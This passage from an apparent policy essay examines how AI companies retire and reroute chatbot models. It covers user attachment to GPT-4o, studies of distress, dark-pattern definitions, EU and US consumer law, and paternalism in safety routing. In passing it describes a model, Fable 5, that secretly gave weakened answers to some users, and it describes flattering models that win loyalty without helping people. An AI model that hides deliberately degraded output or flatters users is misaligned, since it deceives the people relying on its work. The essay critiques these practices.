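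Even most GPT-4o users are missing from these samples. If OpenAI's 0.1% referred to paying users, at least 35,000 people were still choosing the model each day in January 2026. Wu's 6,270 accounts, gathered over eight months, would equal at most 18% of that number, or less than 1% of the daily users if the 0.1% referred to all users. Users who didn't post may have cared less, or they may have cared just as much but disliked posting about it. The posts do show that some people felt the loss keenly, and the range of reasons people gave.

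In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) found attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones, and attributed the gap to culture. The methods are too weak to support that conclusion. Naito used only 150 posts, was the only human coder, and put posts with an ambiguous emotional tone in the more emotional category. These posts were more common in Japanese, so this rule would widen the gap even if the two groups felt the same.

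### Anger at losing a choice

Three subscribers who opened ChatGPT on August 8, 2025, and found GPT-4o gone might object for different reasons. A novelist whose prompts no longer produce usable drafts has a practical complaint. A better model would resolve it, and a few weeks to rewrite the prompts might too. A lonely person who had named the chatbot is grieving, and a better model is little comfort. The third subscriber hardly used GPT-4o but resents OpenAI for removing it without asking. This resentment at losing a choice is called reactance, and putting GPT-4o back in the menu might end it even if the subscriber never selected it.

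Psychologists measure reactance mainly through anger and negative thoughts. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, researchers asked whether a message made participants feel irritated or angry and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavorable. They asked separately whether the message had "tried to make a decision for me". These questions would detect the last subscriber's resentment but could miss the lonely person's sadness.

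*Don't touch that dial* studied how about 500 people responded to changes in a smart thermostat's settings. Those who got no explanation reported more anger than those who got one (an average of 1.77 versus 1.49, or about 0.3 standard deviations) and more negative thoughts (2.83 versus 2.44, or about 0.4 standard deviations). The evidence that they felt a greater threat to their freedom was weaker. Explaining a change therefore seems to reduce reactance somewhat, though few people are as attached to a thermostat setting as some users were to GPT-4o.

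Lai looked for signs of reactance in the protest. If people were angry about losing a choice, posts that mentioned the loss should use more rights language, such as "consent" and "democracy". A word search found such language in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others. There was no reliable difference in the language of grief and betrayal. Among posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used rights language.

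The jump is based on 31 posts, 16 of which used the language of rights. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The uncertainty is greater if a few accounts wrote several of the posts.

The main comparison also has problems. The word search found only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw a complaint about lost choice, so most of those posts ended up in the comparison group. That would normally make a real difference look smaller. But Lai's two word lists, which were meant to be separate, are similar. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive wording and "consent" as an example of rights language, so a single phrase may have counted as both.

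Events after GPT-4o's return also fit reactance, though loosely. OpenAI restored the option in August, and by January very few people were using it on a given day. Some of those who demanded GPT-4o back may have cared more about having the option than about using it. But use may also have fallen because the newer models had improved and OpenAI was routing some emotional messages away from GPT-4o. The people who stopped using it may never have protested its removal.

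### How much distress do these changes cause?

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases in which a company changed or shut down an AI that people used for companionship, including the removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of these cases, the researchers ran text classifiers on about seven million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They also tracked forums about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for trends unrelated to the change.

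On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when a change took effect, and the odds for stress rose by 6%. The odds for suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, a rise of this size would bring the figure to about 2.2%. Changes that removed or restricted something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself, raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% compared with other changes.

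These figures describe what people wrote on Reddit, which is an imperfect guide to their health. A classifier trained on posts from a suicide forum might flag "they killed my best friend" whether or not the writer is in danger. The people who post after a removal may differ from those who posted before it. Do and colleagues also included most changes only if users had complained publicly, which skews the sample toward more painful ones.

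### Does attachment show value or harm?

OpenAI and the protesters could draw opposite conclusions from the same attachment. Wu argues that a model becomes more valuable to people as they learn how it behaves and develop ways of working with it, and that a new model with better average performance may not replace that value. Some people in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. In Wu's sample, about 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to stigma, such as descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

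However, a model that flatters people could win their loyalty without helping them. Do and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, but also an experiment in which heavier chatbot users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Talayeh Aledavood, a co-author, warned in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that people should not assume that what feels good now is good for them in the long term.

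Users' grief doesn't show whether the attachment was good for them, because people miss things that harm them, such as cigarettes, as well as good friends. It would help to know how users who were attached to GPT-4o were doing six months after they lost it, including whether they saw more of other people and whether they felt better or worse. Nobody appears to have published such a follow-up. The study by Do and colleagues ended after 14 days, by which time expressions of stress had begun to decline.

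The reasons probably differ from person to person. The novelist lost a useful tool and may not have relied on it in an unhealthy way. The lonely user may have been getting real comfort, putting off calling a friend, or both. OpenAI's clinicians judged that GPT-5 handled emotional reliance better than GPT-4o did, which is a reason to worry about GPT-4o's replies but doesn't show that any particular user was worse off for using it.

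Losing a model abruptly can hurt people even if their attachment to it was bad for them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the sudden loss of a companion as a harm in its own right, one that may cause grief, depression and feelings of abandonment. A company that believes its model has made people dependent therefore has more reason to plan the model's retirement carefully.

### Ways to retire a model

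The simplest measure is to give users notice. They had none in August 2025 and 15 days in 2026. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the difference was clearest among those who were more attached. In the Reddit data, changes made without adequate notice did not produce a detectably worse immediate reaction, but depressive language increased faster over the following days. Do and colleagues counted about a week as adequate in one case, so their results can't show how much notice is enough. Notice also gives people time to organize, which may be one reason the protest peaked in February.

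Keeping both models available during a transition gives people time to compare them and adapt their work. Subscribers had six months to do this after GPT-4o returned, though they learned the final date only two weeks before the end. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. Those extra seven weeks helped workplaces that depended on the model for practical reasons, but not subscribers with personal accounts who were attached to it.

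For attached users, a long transition may also prolong their distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people who thought a change was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it, while people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. OpenAI had reversed the first removal within days, so protesters had good reason to hope it would reverse the second.

OpenAI limited the restored GPT-4o to paying users, but ability to pay has little to do with how much someone needs the model or how much it might harm them. A free user who had talked to GPT-4o every night lost it in August, while a new subscriber could start using it in September. If a company thinks a model encourages unhealthy reliance, it could close the model to new users and let existing users leave gradually. Charging for access also gives the company a financial reason to keep serving the people who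 are most attached.

Do and colleagues count continued access to an old model as transition support, along with refunds, exported conversations and farewell interactions. When a company offered no support, the odds of lonely language rose by a further 49%. But only eight of the 30 cases had any support, so the study can't show which form helps most, or whether the companies that offered it also handled the change better in other ways.

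Tone controls let a company retire a model but keep some of its manner. Keeman and Keeman tested the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy and found almost no difference in the scores. However, they instructed every model to "be warm", which may have hidden a difference that ChatGPT users noticed. The result may support tone controls more than it undermines the protesters' claim, since it suggests that a newer model can sound about as empathetic as GPT-4o when asked, at least to an AI judge.

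Tone controls offer less to people who missed a particular companion, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) predicted that these controls would not be enough for GPT-4o's most devoted users. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes Reddit users who tried to recreate their companions on GPT-5 and exchanged advice on how to do it, including one who thought it was almost impossible for theirs. Another user, quoted by Lai, had wanted only "a chance to say goodbye" to GPT-4o, which subscribers got with the February notice but not with the August removal.

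## When does steering become a dark pattern?

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI routed some emotional messages to another model while ChatGPT's menu still showed GPT-4o. When it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, it removed the name from the menu. Both changes could upset subscribers, but only the routing could mislead them about which model they were confiding in. Researchers and regulators have studied deceptive design for more than a decade, mostly in online shops, cookie banners and subscriptions, and much of their work also applies to model menus.

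### What the definitions turn on

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010. *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) quotes his definition of them as "tricks used in websites and apps" that get people to do things they didn't mean to do, such as buying something or signing up. *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* (Hurwitz, 2020) describes them more loosely as any digital design that influences people in ways that may not align with their interests. That would make almost any profitable default suspect. Free ChatGPT accounts open on OpenAI's cheapest model, which won't suit every user, but OpenAI says so openly, so it is hard to call this default a trick.

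In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues sorted examples that designers had collected into five types. All five could occur in a model menu:

- *Nagging* interrupts people repeatedly, for example by asking in every chat whether they want to return to the default model.
- *Obstruction* makes a task harder than it needs to be. A shop might let members cancel only by phone or email, and a chatbot might reset the user's choice of model at the start of every chat.
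- *Sneaking* hides or delays information, as when a company sends messages to a new model under the old one's name.
- *Interface interference* makes one option more prominent, with a bright button for the recommended model and gray text for the rest.
- *Forced action* requires something unrelated, such as sharing contacts before choosing a model.

These types classify methods but don't establish when a method is wrong. For example, Chrome's redesigned security warning used a bright button and gray text, but few people would call it a dark pattern.

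*Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, added the conditions that the design benefits the service and leads users into unintended and potentially harmful decisions. The team's software visited about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns, on roughly 11% of the sites. The true share was probably higher, because the software analyzed only text. Such a search would miss an unannounced switch of models, because the menu looks the same whichever model answers.

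*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), by Mathur and two co-authors, reports that some critics were dismissing research on dark patterns as "academic handwringing about aggressive marketing", and tries to explain what the objectionable designs have in common. Some designs change the choices people have, by removing an option or making it take more effort than another. Others change the information people have, by hiding facts or creating false beliefs. The paper also considers the harm these designs may do. Users may lose money, privacy, time or control over a decision. People who never used the product may also be harmed if the design weakens competition or trust in the market.

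Both distinctions help with AI models. Moving a legacy model into the settings makes it take more effort to choose but leaves the menu accurate, whereas routing requests to another model under the old name changes what users believe they are using. Fable 5's hidden limits could also have harmed people who never used Fable, by distorting outside tests of the model.

### Does intent matter?

Brignull's word "tricks" implies that the designer means to fool someone. This fits how people ordinarily assign blame. For example, it would be unfair to call the bug that shortened ChatGPT's "Extended" thinking time a trick.

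But intent is a poor test of whether a design needs fixing. Outsiders can seldom find out what a company intended, and sometimes there was little intent behind the design. Suppose a company tries 20 layouts for its model picker and keeps the one that leads to the lowest computing costs. That may be the layout in which people can't find the expensive model, though nobody set out to hide it. The company has still chosen a design that saves money by confusing people, and once someone complains, it can no longer say it didn't know.

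California's privacy law defines a dark pattern by its effect, as an interface that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The state's rules treat the company's intent as a factor, but not a decisive one.

### How well the tricks work

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran the best-known experiments on dark patterns and published them in 2021 as *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They surveyed roughly 2,000 American adults on privacy, then offered them an identity theft protection plan that was free for six months and had a monthly fee after that. Participants learned only at the end that the offer was fictitious.

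The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild design, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", so refusing took at least one more screen. In the aggressive design, people who tried to refuse also had to sit through pages about identity theft, each with a countdown, and then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure.

Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator:

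| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the two aggressive figures implies that about one person in eight quit the survey. Those who stayed were angrier than the control group. The mild design more than doubled acceptance without provoking that backlash, which makes it more tempting for a company that wants to keep its customers. People with less education were significantly more likely to give in to the mild design. Later findings are mixed on whether education protects people from dark patterns in general.

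Raising the monthly fee from $2.99 to $8.99 did not significantly change how many people accepted. A second experiment tested the tricks separately. Hidden information, obstruction and trick questions worked best, while urging people to act immediately did not help.

Obstruction also had the largest effect in a field experiment on cookie banners. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that varied the banners they saw while browsing. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance more than purely visual changes did. The results are preliminary, and people care less about most cookie banners than about a model they have used for a year. Still, the results suggest that moving a model behind "Configure" steers more people than printing its name in gray.

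Recognizing a dark pattern doesn't make people immune to it. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 406 people and found that they, especially the young, often recognized manipulative designs but were unsure how these could harm them. This is a reason not to rely on general warnings about manipulation. A notice that a different model wrote the reply is more useful because it corrects a specific false belief.

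### European law in late 2026

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act seems to be the obvious rule to apply, since it prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator would have to prove this effect on users' decisions, but not that anyone lost money.

However, Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. On August 31, 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Article 25 therefore probably doesn't cover ChatGPT's model menu, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

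The classification still brings other duties from January 2027, when OpenAI will have to assess and reduce serious risks from its service, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. It is unclear how far these duties extend beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only some of its European users, and that the chat function might count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If it does, approved researchers could request data on how well OpenAI's safeguards work. The data might finally show how often OpenAI misroutes emotional chats, if it still routes them.

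The EU's AI Act covers chatbots, but its test is much harder to meet. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator must show that the technique materially distorted someone's behavior, or was meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that the decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to cause it. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended the harm. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

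Routing emotional conversations to a different model would be hard to punish under Article 5, because that model probably gave suicidal users better answers on average. A programmer who lost a week to code that Fable had secretly weakened would have a stronger complaint, but a lost week may not count as significant harm.

Ordinary consumer law is more promising. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, and covers what happens before, during and after a sale. To show that a practice is misleading, an authority must show that the company gave false information or left out something important, and that this was likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It doesn't need to prove intent or actual loss. This test seems to fit the case of a subscriber who keeps paying for ChatGPT to talk to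 GPT-4o without knowing that another model writes some of the replies.

But the directive protects consumers, and Fable's hidden limits mainly affected a small number of organizations. The directive would not protect the companies most likely to have received weakened answers.

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 would prohibit any online interface "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behavior. The wording resembles Article 25, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. That would include traders that offer chatbots. A regulator would need to show only that the interface was likely to have one of these effects.

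The proposal expressly counts continuing to use a service as a consumer's decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company therefore could not defend a silent switch by saying that the user had already paid and had nothing left to decide. Under the proposal, personal circumstances can also make anyone vulnerable, whatever their age or health. Someone who turns to a chatbot after a death in the family might qualify.

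*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a blacklist of ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, including pre-ticked extras, false claims of low stock and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, and fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies would also have to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use. It is unclear whether a chatbot's flattery counts as such a feature, and a flattering tone is harder to isolate than endless scrolling.

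In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The research on defaults supports this criticism, since many people will never look for an off switch.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and companies would then have a year to comply.

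### What American regulators have to prove

The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive or unfair business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that it was *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices or actions. It doesn't have to prove intent. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

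A separate law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, covers subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC only has to prove that the seller failed to meet one of these requirements.

In 2023, the FTC used both laws against Amazon, accusing it of signing people up for Prime without proper consent and making it hard to leave. Canceling took four pages and six clicks, according to the FTC, and Amazon's own staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Shortly before the trial in September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Days into the trial, Amazon agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $2.5 billion: a $1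 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

The settlement is most relevant to how AI companies sell subscriptions. If ChatGPT Plus took one click to join and six to cancel, the FTC would have a recent case to follow. But the subscription law doesn't address which model answers a paying customer, so a complaint about switching models without telling the customer would have to rely on Section 5.

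Such a complaint would be plausible. The model name beside the message box is a claim about which model will answer. It is material if people choose or pay for the service because of it, as some GPT-4o subscribers plainly did. OpenAI could reply that it had announced the routing in a blog post, but the FTC has long held that fine print elsewhere can't correct a misleading main claim. Section 5 may also reach further than European consumer law, because the FTC has used it to protect business customers, as in its case against the fuel card company FleetCor. No US or European regulator appears to have brought a case over a silent change of AI model.

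### Four cases, four tests

The definitions and laws overlap enough to give four practical tests: whether users knew about the steering, how easily they could avoid it, whose interest it served, and whether they had paid for a model by name. The table applies these tests to ChatGPT's 2025 router (assuming it saved OpenAI money), to the emotional routing before replies had labels, and to Anthropic's hidden and visible safeguards.

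| | Cost-saving router | Unlabeled emotional routing | Fable 5's hidden limits | Claude's visible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did users know? | Yes, OpenAI announced it at launch | Only if they asked ChatGPT or had read about it | Only if they had read page 13 of the system card | Yes, Claude shows a notice and the new model's name |
| Could they opt out? | Subscribers could, in the menu; free users could not | No | Only by using another model | They can stop the switch, but not the block |
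| Whose interest did it serve? | OpenAI's, and users' when they wanted speed | Users', by OpenAI's account | Other people's, and perhaps Anthropic's | Mainly other people's |
| Had they paid for a named model? | Subscribers had paid for "GPT-5", which covered both models | Many had, for GPT-4o | Yes, for Fable 5 | Yes, and they know when they don't get it |
| Dark pattern? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

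The router is the only one of the four that mainly served the company, but that alone doesn't make it a dark pattern. It is fair for a business to save money if it doesn't mislead anyone about what it is selling. "Auto" means that software will choose the model, and it does. It would be a dark pattern if OpenAI sold a setting called "Thinking" and sent some of those messages to the fast model whenever its computers were busy. Free users couldn't opt out of the router, which is a restriction, but they hadn't paid for a particular model either.

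Emotional routing is harder to classify. Users rely on the model name in the menu when they decide how much to confide, how far to trust a reply and whether to renew their subscription, and OpenAI left them with the wrong information for those decisions. This matters even if, as a defender could argue under Mathur's 2019 definition, the routing did not benefit OpenAI or lead users into harmful decisions. A label on each rerouted reply would have removed most of the deception, leaving the complaint that users couldn't refuse the switch.

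Fable's hidden limits are more clearly a dark pattern than ChatGPT's routing. They were designed to be secret, and users had no way to check for them, whereas someone who suspected ChatGPT's routing could at least ask which model was answering.

Claude's fallback avoids being a dark pattern mainly because the user is notified. The option to turn the fallback off adds little, since the block remains. The model picker stays on the weaker model, which counts against the design because it creates the kind of unequal effort that Mathur and colleagues describe, though the user can see the setting and undo it.

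Notice is the most important of the tests, because without it users can't opt out, complain or switch to another provider. Silently switching models is worse when the user has paid for a specific one, since they aren't getting what they bought. Knowing whose interest the design serves helps us judge whether a restriction is justified, but it is little help in judging whether users were deceived.

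### Does a protective purpose excuse the design?

A company might reply, with some justification, that the same design can be wrong in a shop and right in a safety system. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues discuss "bright patterns" and added friction as ways to protect people, and these can use the same techniques that a shop uses to sell insurance. Chrome put the link to a suspicious site behind an extra click. A cookie banner that hid the "refuse" option that way would be a dark pattern, but Chrome had a good reason to make one choice harder and showed users the reason.

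A design's purpose can therefore justify making some options harder to choose than others, but it is much less able to justify misleading users. Deceiving users to protect them is usually unnecessary, since defaults keep most of their effect when people know about them. The deception also affects many people who need no protection. In the earlier worked example, about seven of every eight chats flagged for distress were false alarms, so switching models without telling users would mislead about seven people who needed no help for every one who did, and a labeled switch would have helped that person just as well.

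Outsiders also can't verify why a company reroutes messages. A router that silently moves sad messages to a more careful model can do the same with expensive messages and a cheaper model, and users would see the same menu either way. If good intentions excused the silence, a company would only have to claim them. American law partly reflects this, since the FTC must weigh a practice's benefits before calling it unfair but not before calling it deceptive.

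The reply is strongest when the safeguard protects other people and a notice would help an attacker. Banks face the same problem. They don't tell customers which signs of fraud made them block a payment, because thieves would learn to avoid those signs, but they do let customers know that the payment was declined. An AI company can likewise keep its classifier's rules secret and still tell users that a weaker model wrote the answer, though an attacker will learn something from that.

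Pretending might be defensible against a known attacker. Security teams sometimes build decoy systems to waste an intruder's time, and these fail if the intruder recognizes them. An AI company with strong evidence that an account belonged to a criminal group could make a similar case for giving that account useless code. Fable's limits applied without such evidence to anyone who asked for help building advanced language models, including academics and startups who had every right to ask.

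## Is steering users to safer models paternalistic?

A company can tell users about every change of model and still treat adults as if they couldn't choose for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only to make that person better off. Such an act may still be right.

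ChatGPT's emotional routing seems paternalistic. A subscriber who had picked GPT-4o to plan a dinner party, and then wrote "I'm so tired of pretending I'm fine", could get a reply from GPT-5 instead. OpenAI hadn't asked for consent, and it said the purpose was to support people in distress. The default on free accounts is harder to call paternalistic, because starting people on Luna doesn't override a choice they made, and it saves OpenAI money.

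### Someone has to set the default

The best-known defense of steering people for their own good comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), they imagine a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director could start with the food she thinks is best for them, arrange the food at random, or put the most fattening dishes first. She could also try to give people what they would have chosen anyway, but if the order changes what they take, many of them had no settled preference to follow. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should put the fruit before the desserts and leave customers free to choose dessert.

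An AI company is in much the same position when someone opens an account, since some model has to answer the first message. Most newcomers have no opinion about Luna and Sol, so the company can't simply follow their wishes. It could make everyone choose a model before starting, but Sunstein and Thaler call that paternalistic too, because some people would rather not choose. A newcomer who knows only the models' names also gains little from being asked.

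On this view, a default is acceptable if it makes people better off by their own standards and they can easily switch away from it. This test is hard to apply. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that people often have no stable ranking of their options, so they may have no such standards. Someone might want a flattering model at midnight after a quarrel and a blunt one the next morning, before sending a manuscript to a publisher, and the company has no good way to decide which preference is the real one.

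It helps somewhat to separate people's goals from the means they choose. A person who wants to know whether a business plan will work, but asks a model that praises every plan, has chosen a poor means to their goal. A less flattering default helps them reach it. Someone who wants an hour of cheerful company hasn't made that mistake. For them, the same default replaces their idea of a good conversation with the company's, and it is acceptable mainly because they can change it with a click.

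Other critics say a default can be objectionable even when people can easily opt out. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. They accept that a default leaves people free to choose otherwise, but argue that it can reduce their autonomy, meaning their control over how they weigh the options. They think a government that flashed hidden messages during television programs to make people brush their teeth might threaten liberty more than one that punished drivers for not wearing seat belts, since the drivers at least know what the government wants from them. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Gingerich (2015) quotes, finds "an element of insult" in Sunstein's approach.

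Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies that people keep their agency because they remain free to choose, and that the options are always arranged in some way. Hausman and Welch accept that unavoidable influence is permissible, and they don't object to measures such as cooling-off periods, which give people time to think without pushing them toward an answer. But they maintain that someone who deliberately shapes a choice imposes their will on the chooser, even if an accidental arrangement would have had just as much influence.

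For a model picker, this argument supports explaining the default more than abandoning it. If the company gives its reason beside the model's name, users can weigh it for themselves, and the default would probably keep most of its effect. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) argues that a watchful person should be able to detect each instance of a nudge, and that a general announcement that an institution uses such techniques is not enough. ChatGPT's emotional routing just about passed this test because users could ask which model was answering, though hardly anyone would ask after every reply, especially in a crisis. Fable's limits failed the test because they were hidden.

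### Overriding a choice

None of this justifies sending a message to GPT-5 after the user has picked GPT-4o. Sunstein and Thaler write that they do not aim to defend any approach that blocks individual choices. A company has to set some default for users who haven't chosen a model, but once a user has chosen, it can do what they asked, so it needs a separate reason to override them.

Nick Turley's comparison of emotional routing with the routing of hard questions works for someone who selected "Auto", because that person asked the software to choose a model, but not for someone who selected GPT-4o by name. Even if both users sent the same message and got the same reply from GPT-5, OpenAI would be interfering only with the second user's choice.

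It is harder to say whether some changes are paternalistic. A user who stayed on GPT-4o for a year because it was the default never actively chose it, but may have developed firm reasons for keeping it. A company that moves this user to a new default is not overriding an explicit choice, though the user may feel that it is. The company should at least make it easy to switch back.

Retiring a model removes a choice altogether. This is paternalistic if the company's aim is to protect the people who love the model, but not if its reasons are commercial, such as low use or high running costs. Companies have no duty to offer a product forever. OpenAI's notice about GPT-4o gave only commercial reasons. If OpenAI was also worried about emotional reliance, as its other statements suggest, the decision was partly paternalistic, and the company didn't defend it as such.

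Some opponents of nudging expect mild measures to lead to severe ones. An essay in Cato Unbound describes how small steps could turn automatic enrollment in a pension into compulsory saving, because each new rule makes the next look moderate. It cites smoking bans, which began on airplanes and spread to bars and restaurants. OpenAI took similar steps with GPT-4o, first replacing it as the default, then overriding some users' choice of it and finally removing it. But OpenAI could have removed it without the earlier steps, as it briefly did in August 2025. A company decides which models it offers and doesn't need to prepare the public for each change, as a legislature might. Whether it can justify removing a model therefore matters more than whether it changed the default first.

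### Whom the restriction protects

Mill argued that society may use its power over a competent adult against that person's will only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. An objection based on this principle doesn't apply to Claude's limits on biology and hacking. When Claude moves a student's question about redesigning a venom protein to Opus 5, Anthropic is trying to protect people whom a biological weapon might kill, not to make the student better off.

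Sunstein and Thaler use the term "libertarian benevolence" for defaults that serve vulnerable third parties. Anthropic couldn't rely on such a default here, because defaults work on people without a strong preference, and someone who wants to build a weapon would opt out at once. If the danger is real, the limit has to be a restriction that users can't turn off. The student can then fairly ask whether the restriction is proportionate and whether it burdens the right people.

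Mill considered a similar problem in the sale of poisons, which people bought for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because that would make poisons more expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred to have the seller record the buyer's name, the date, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that a murderer would be easier to trace. He also accepted warning labels because he thought buyers would want to know that a product was poisonous.

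Anthropic's verification programs are closer to the certificate than to the register, since people need approval before doing the restricted work. Mill's complaint applies to them too. The student can't join the biology program as an individual, and a small security firm may lack the credentials for the level it needs. But an engineered disease could kill millions of people, far more than a bottle of arsenic could, so tracing the culprit afterward would be a poor substitute for prevention. Advance approval is easier to defend for work that could contribute to biological weapons than for routine security testing, where the harm is usually smaller and defenders need the same tools as attackers.

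The safeguard raises a separate problem of fairness, because everyone benefits from it while honest researchers bear most of the burden. This doesn't make the safeguard wrong, but it gives those researchers a claim to quick decisions, a process open to individuals, and an appeal when the classifier is mistaken. Anthropic also charges them for biology questions that Claude blocks by mistake, and the unequal burden is a reason not to.

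Limits on AI research are harder to justify, because they protect Anthropic from competitors as well as the public from dangerous models. They aren't paternalistic either, since no one claims that programmers benefit from slower training software. One way to tell which purpose a limit serves is to look at who could get an exemption. A careful rival with strong safeguards should be able to qualify if the limit is meant to prevent danger, just as verified laboratories can get exemptions from limits on biology. If only people who pose no commercial threat could qualify, the limit would mainly be protecting the business.

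A single answer can protect several people. When someone asks which household chemicals give off poisonous gas, a list of products to keep apart helps a parent clearing out a cupboard. Leaving out quantities and methods protects neighbors who could be exposed to the gas, and might also protect a user who is suicidal. Only protecting users from themselves is paternalistic, and the risk to neighbors is reason enough to leave those details out.

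### Soft paternalism and a person in crisis

The strongest case for overriding a user's choice comes from *soft paternalism*, a view developed by the philosopher Joel Feinberg that is fairly hostile to paternalism in general. It allows interference only when the person's choice was not "substantially voluntary" (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*). In Mill's example, someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may grab them, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. Once they know about the danger, a soft paternalist has to let them go on, while a *hard* paternalist would sometimes still hold them back.

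Someone who tells ChatGPT they want to die tonight may be in the same position as the person at the bridge, because severe depression distorts judgment and such crises often pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further argument: we all know we could become depressed, so we would all agree in advance to a short intervention if we did. Sunstein and Thaler cite three criteria for justified paternalism from the political ethicist Dennis Thompson: the person's judgment is impaired, the intervention is temporary and reversible, and it prevents serious and irreversible harm. Replacing the model for one reply to a suicidal person plausibly meets all three.

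This argument has a gap, because OpenAI is overriding the user's choice of whom, or what, to talk to, not a choice to die. A person can be too depressed to think clearly about suicide and still know which chatbot they find easiest to open up to. They probably don't know that GPT-4o was more likely than a later model to miss signs of danger. Not knowing an important fact also makes a choice less voluntary, as it does for the person at the bridge. But the usual remedy for ignorance is information, so this supports telling users about GPT-4o's weakness, preferably when they pick it, more clearly than it supports switching them without asking.

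At the error rates assumed earlier, about seven of every eight flagged chats come from people who aren't in crisis. One of them might be a nurse who knows GPT-4o's faults but picks it after a bad shift because she likes its manner and wants to complain for ten minutes. Her choice is fully voluntary, and on Feinberg's view nobody may override it for her own good.

A defender of routing can reply that the bystander at the bridge often can't tell who knows about the danger. If eight people approach and one of them doesn't know, it seems reasonable to stop all eight for a moment. Similarly, the nurse loses very little if one reply comes from a more careful model. But this defense justifies only a brief check, not grabbing the other seven people every evening after they have said they know about the danger. ChatGPT's router made a new decision at each message and offered no way to decline, so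 each interruption was short, but the nurse couldn't prevent the next one.

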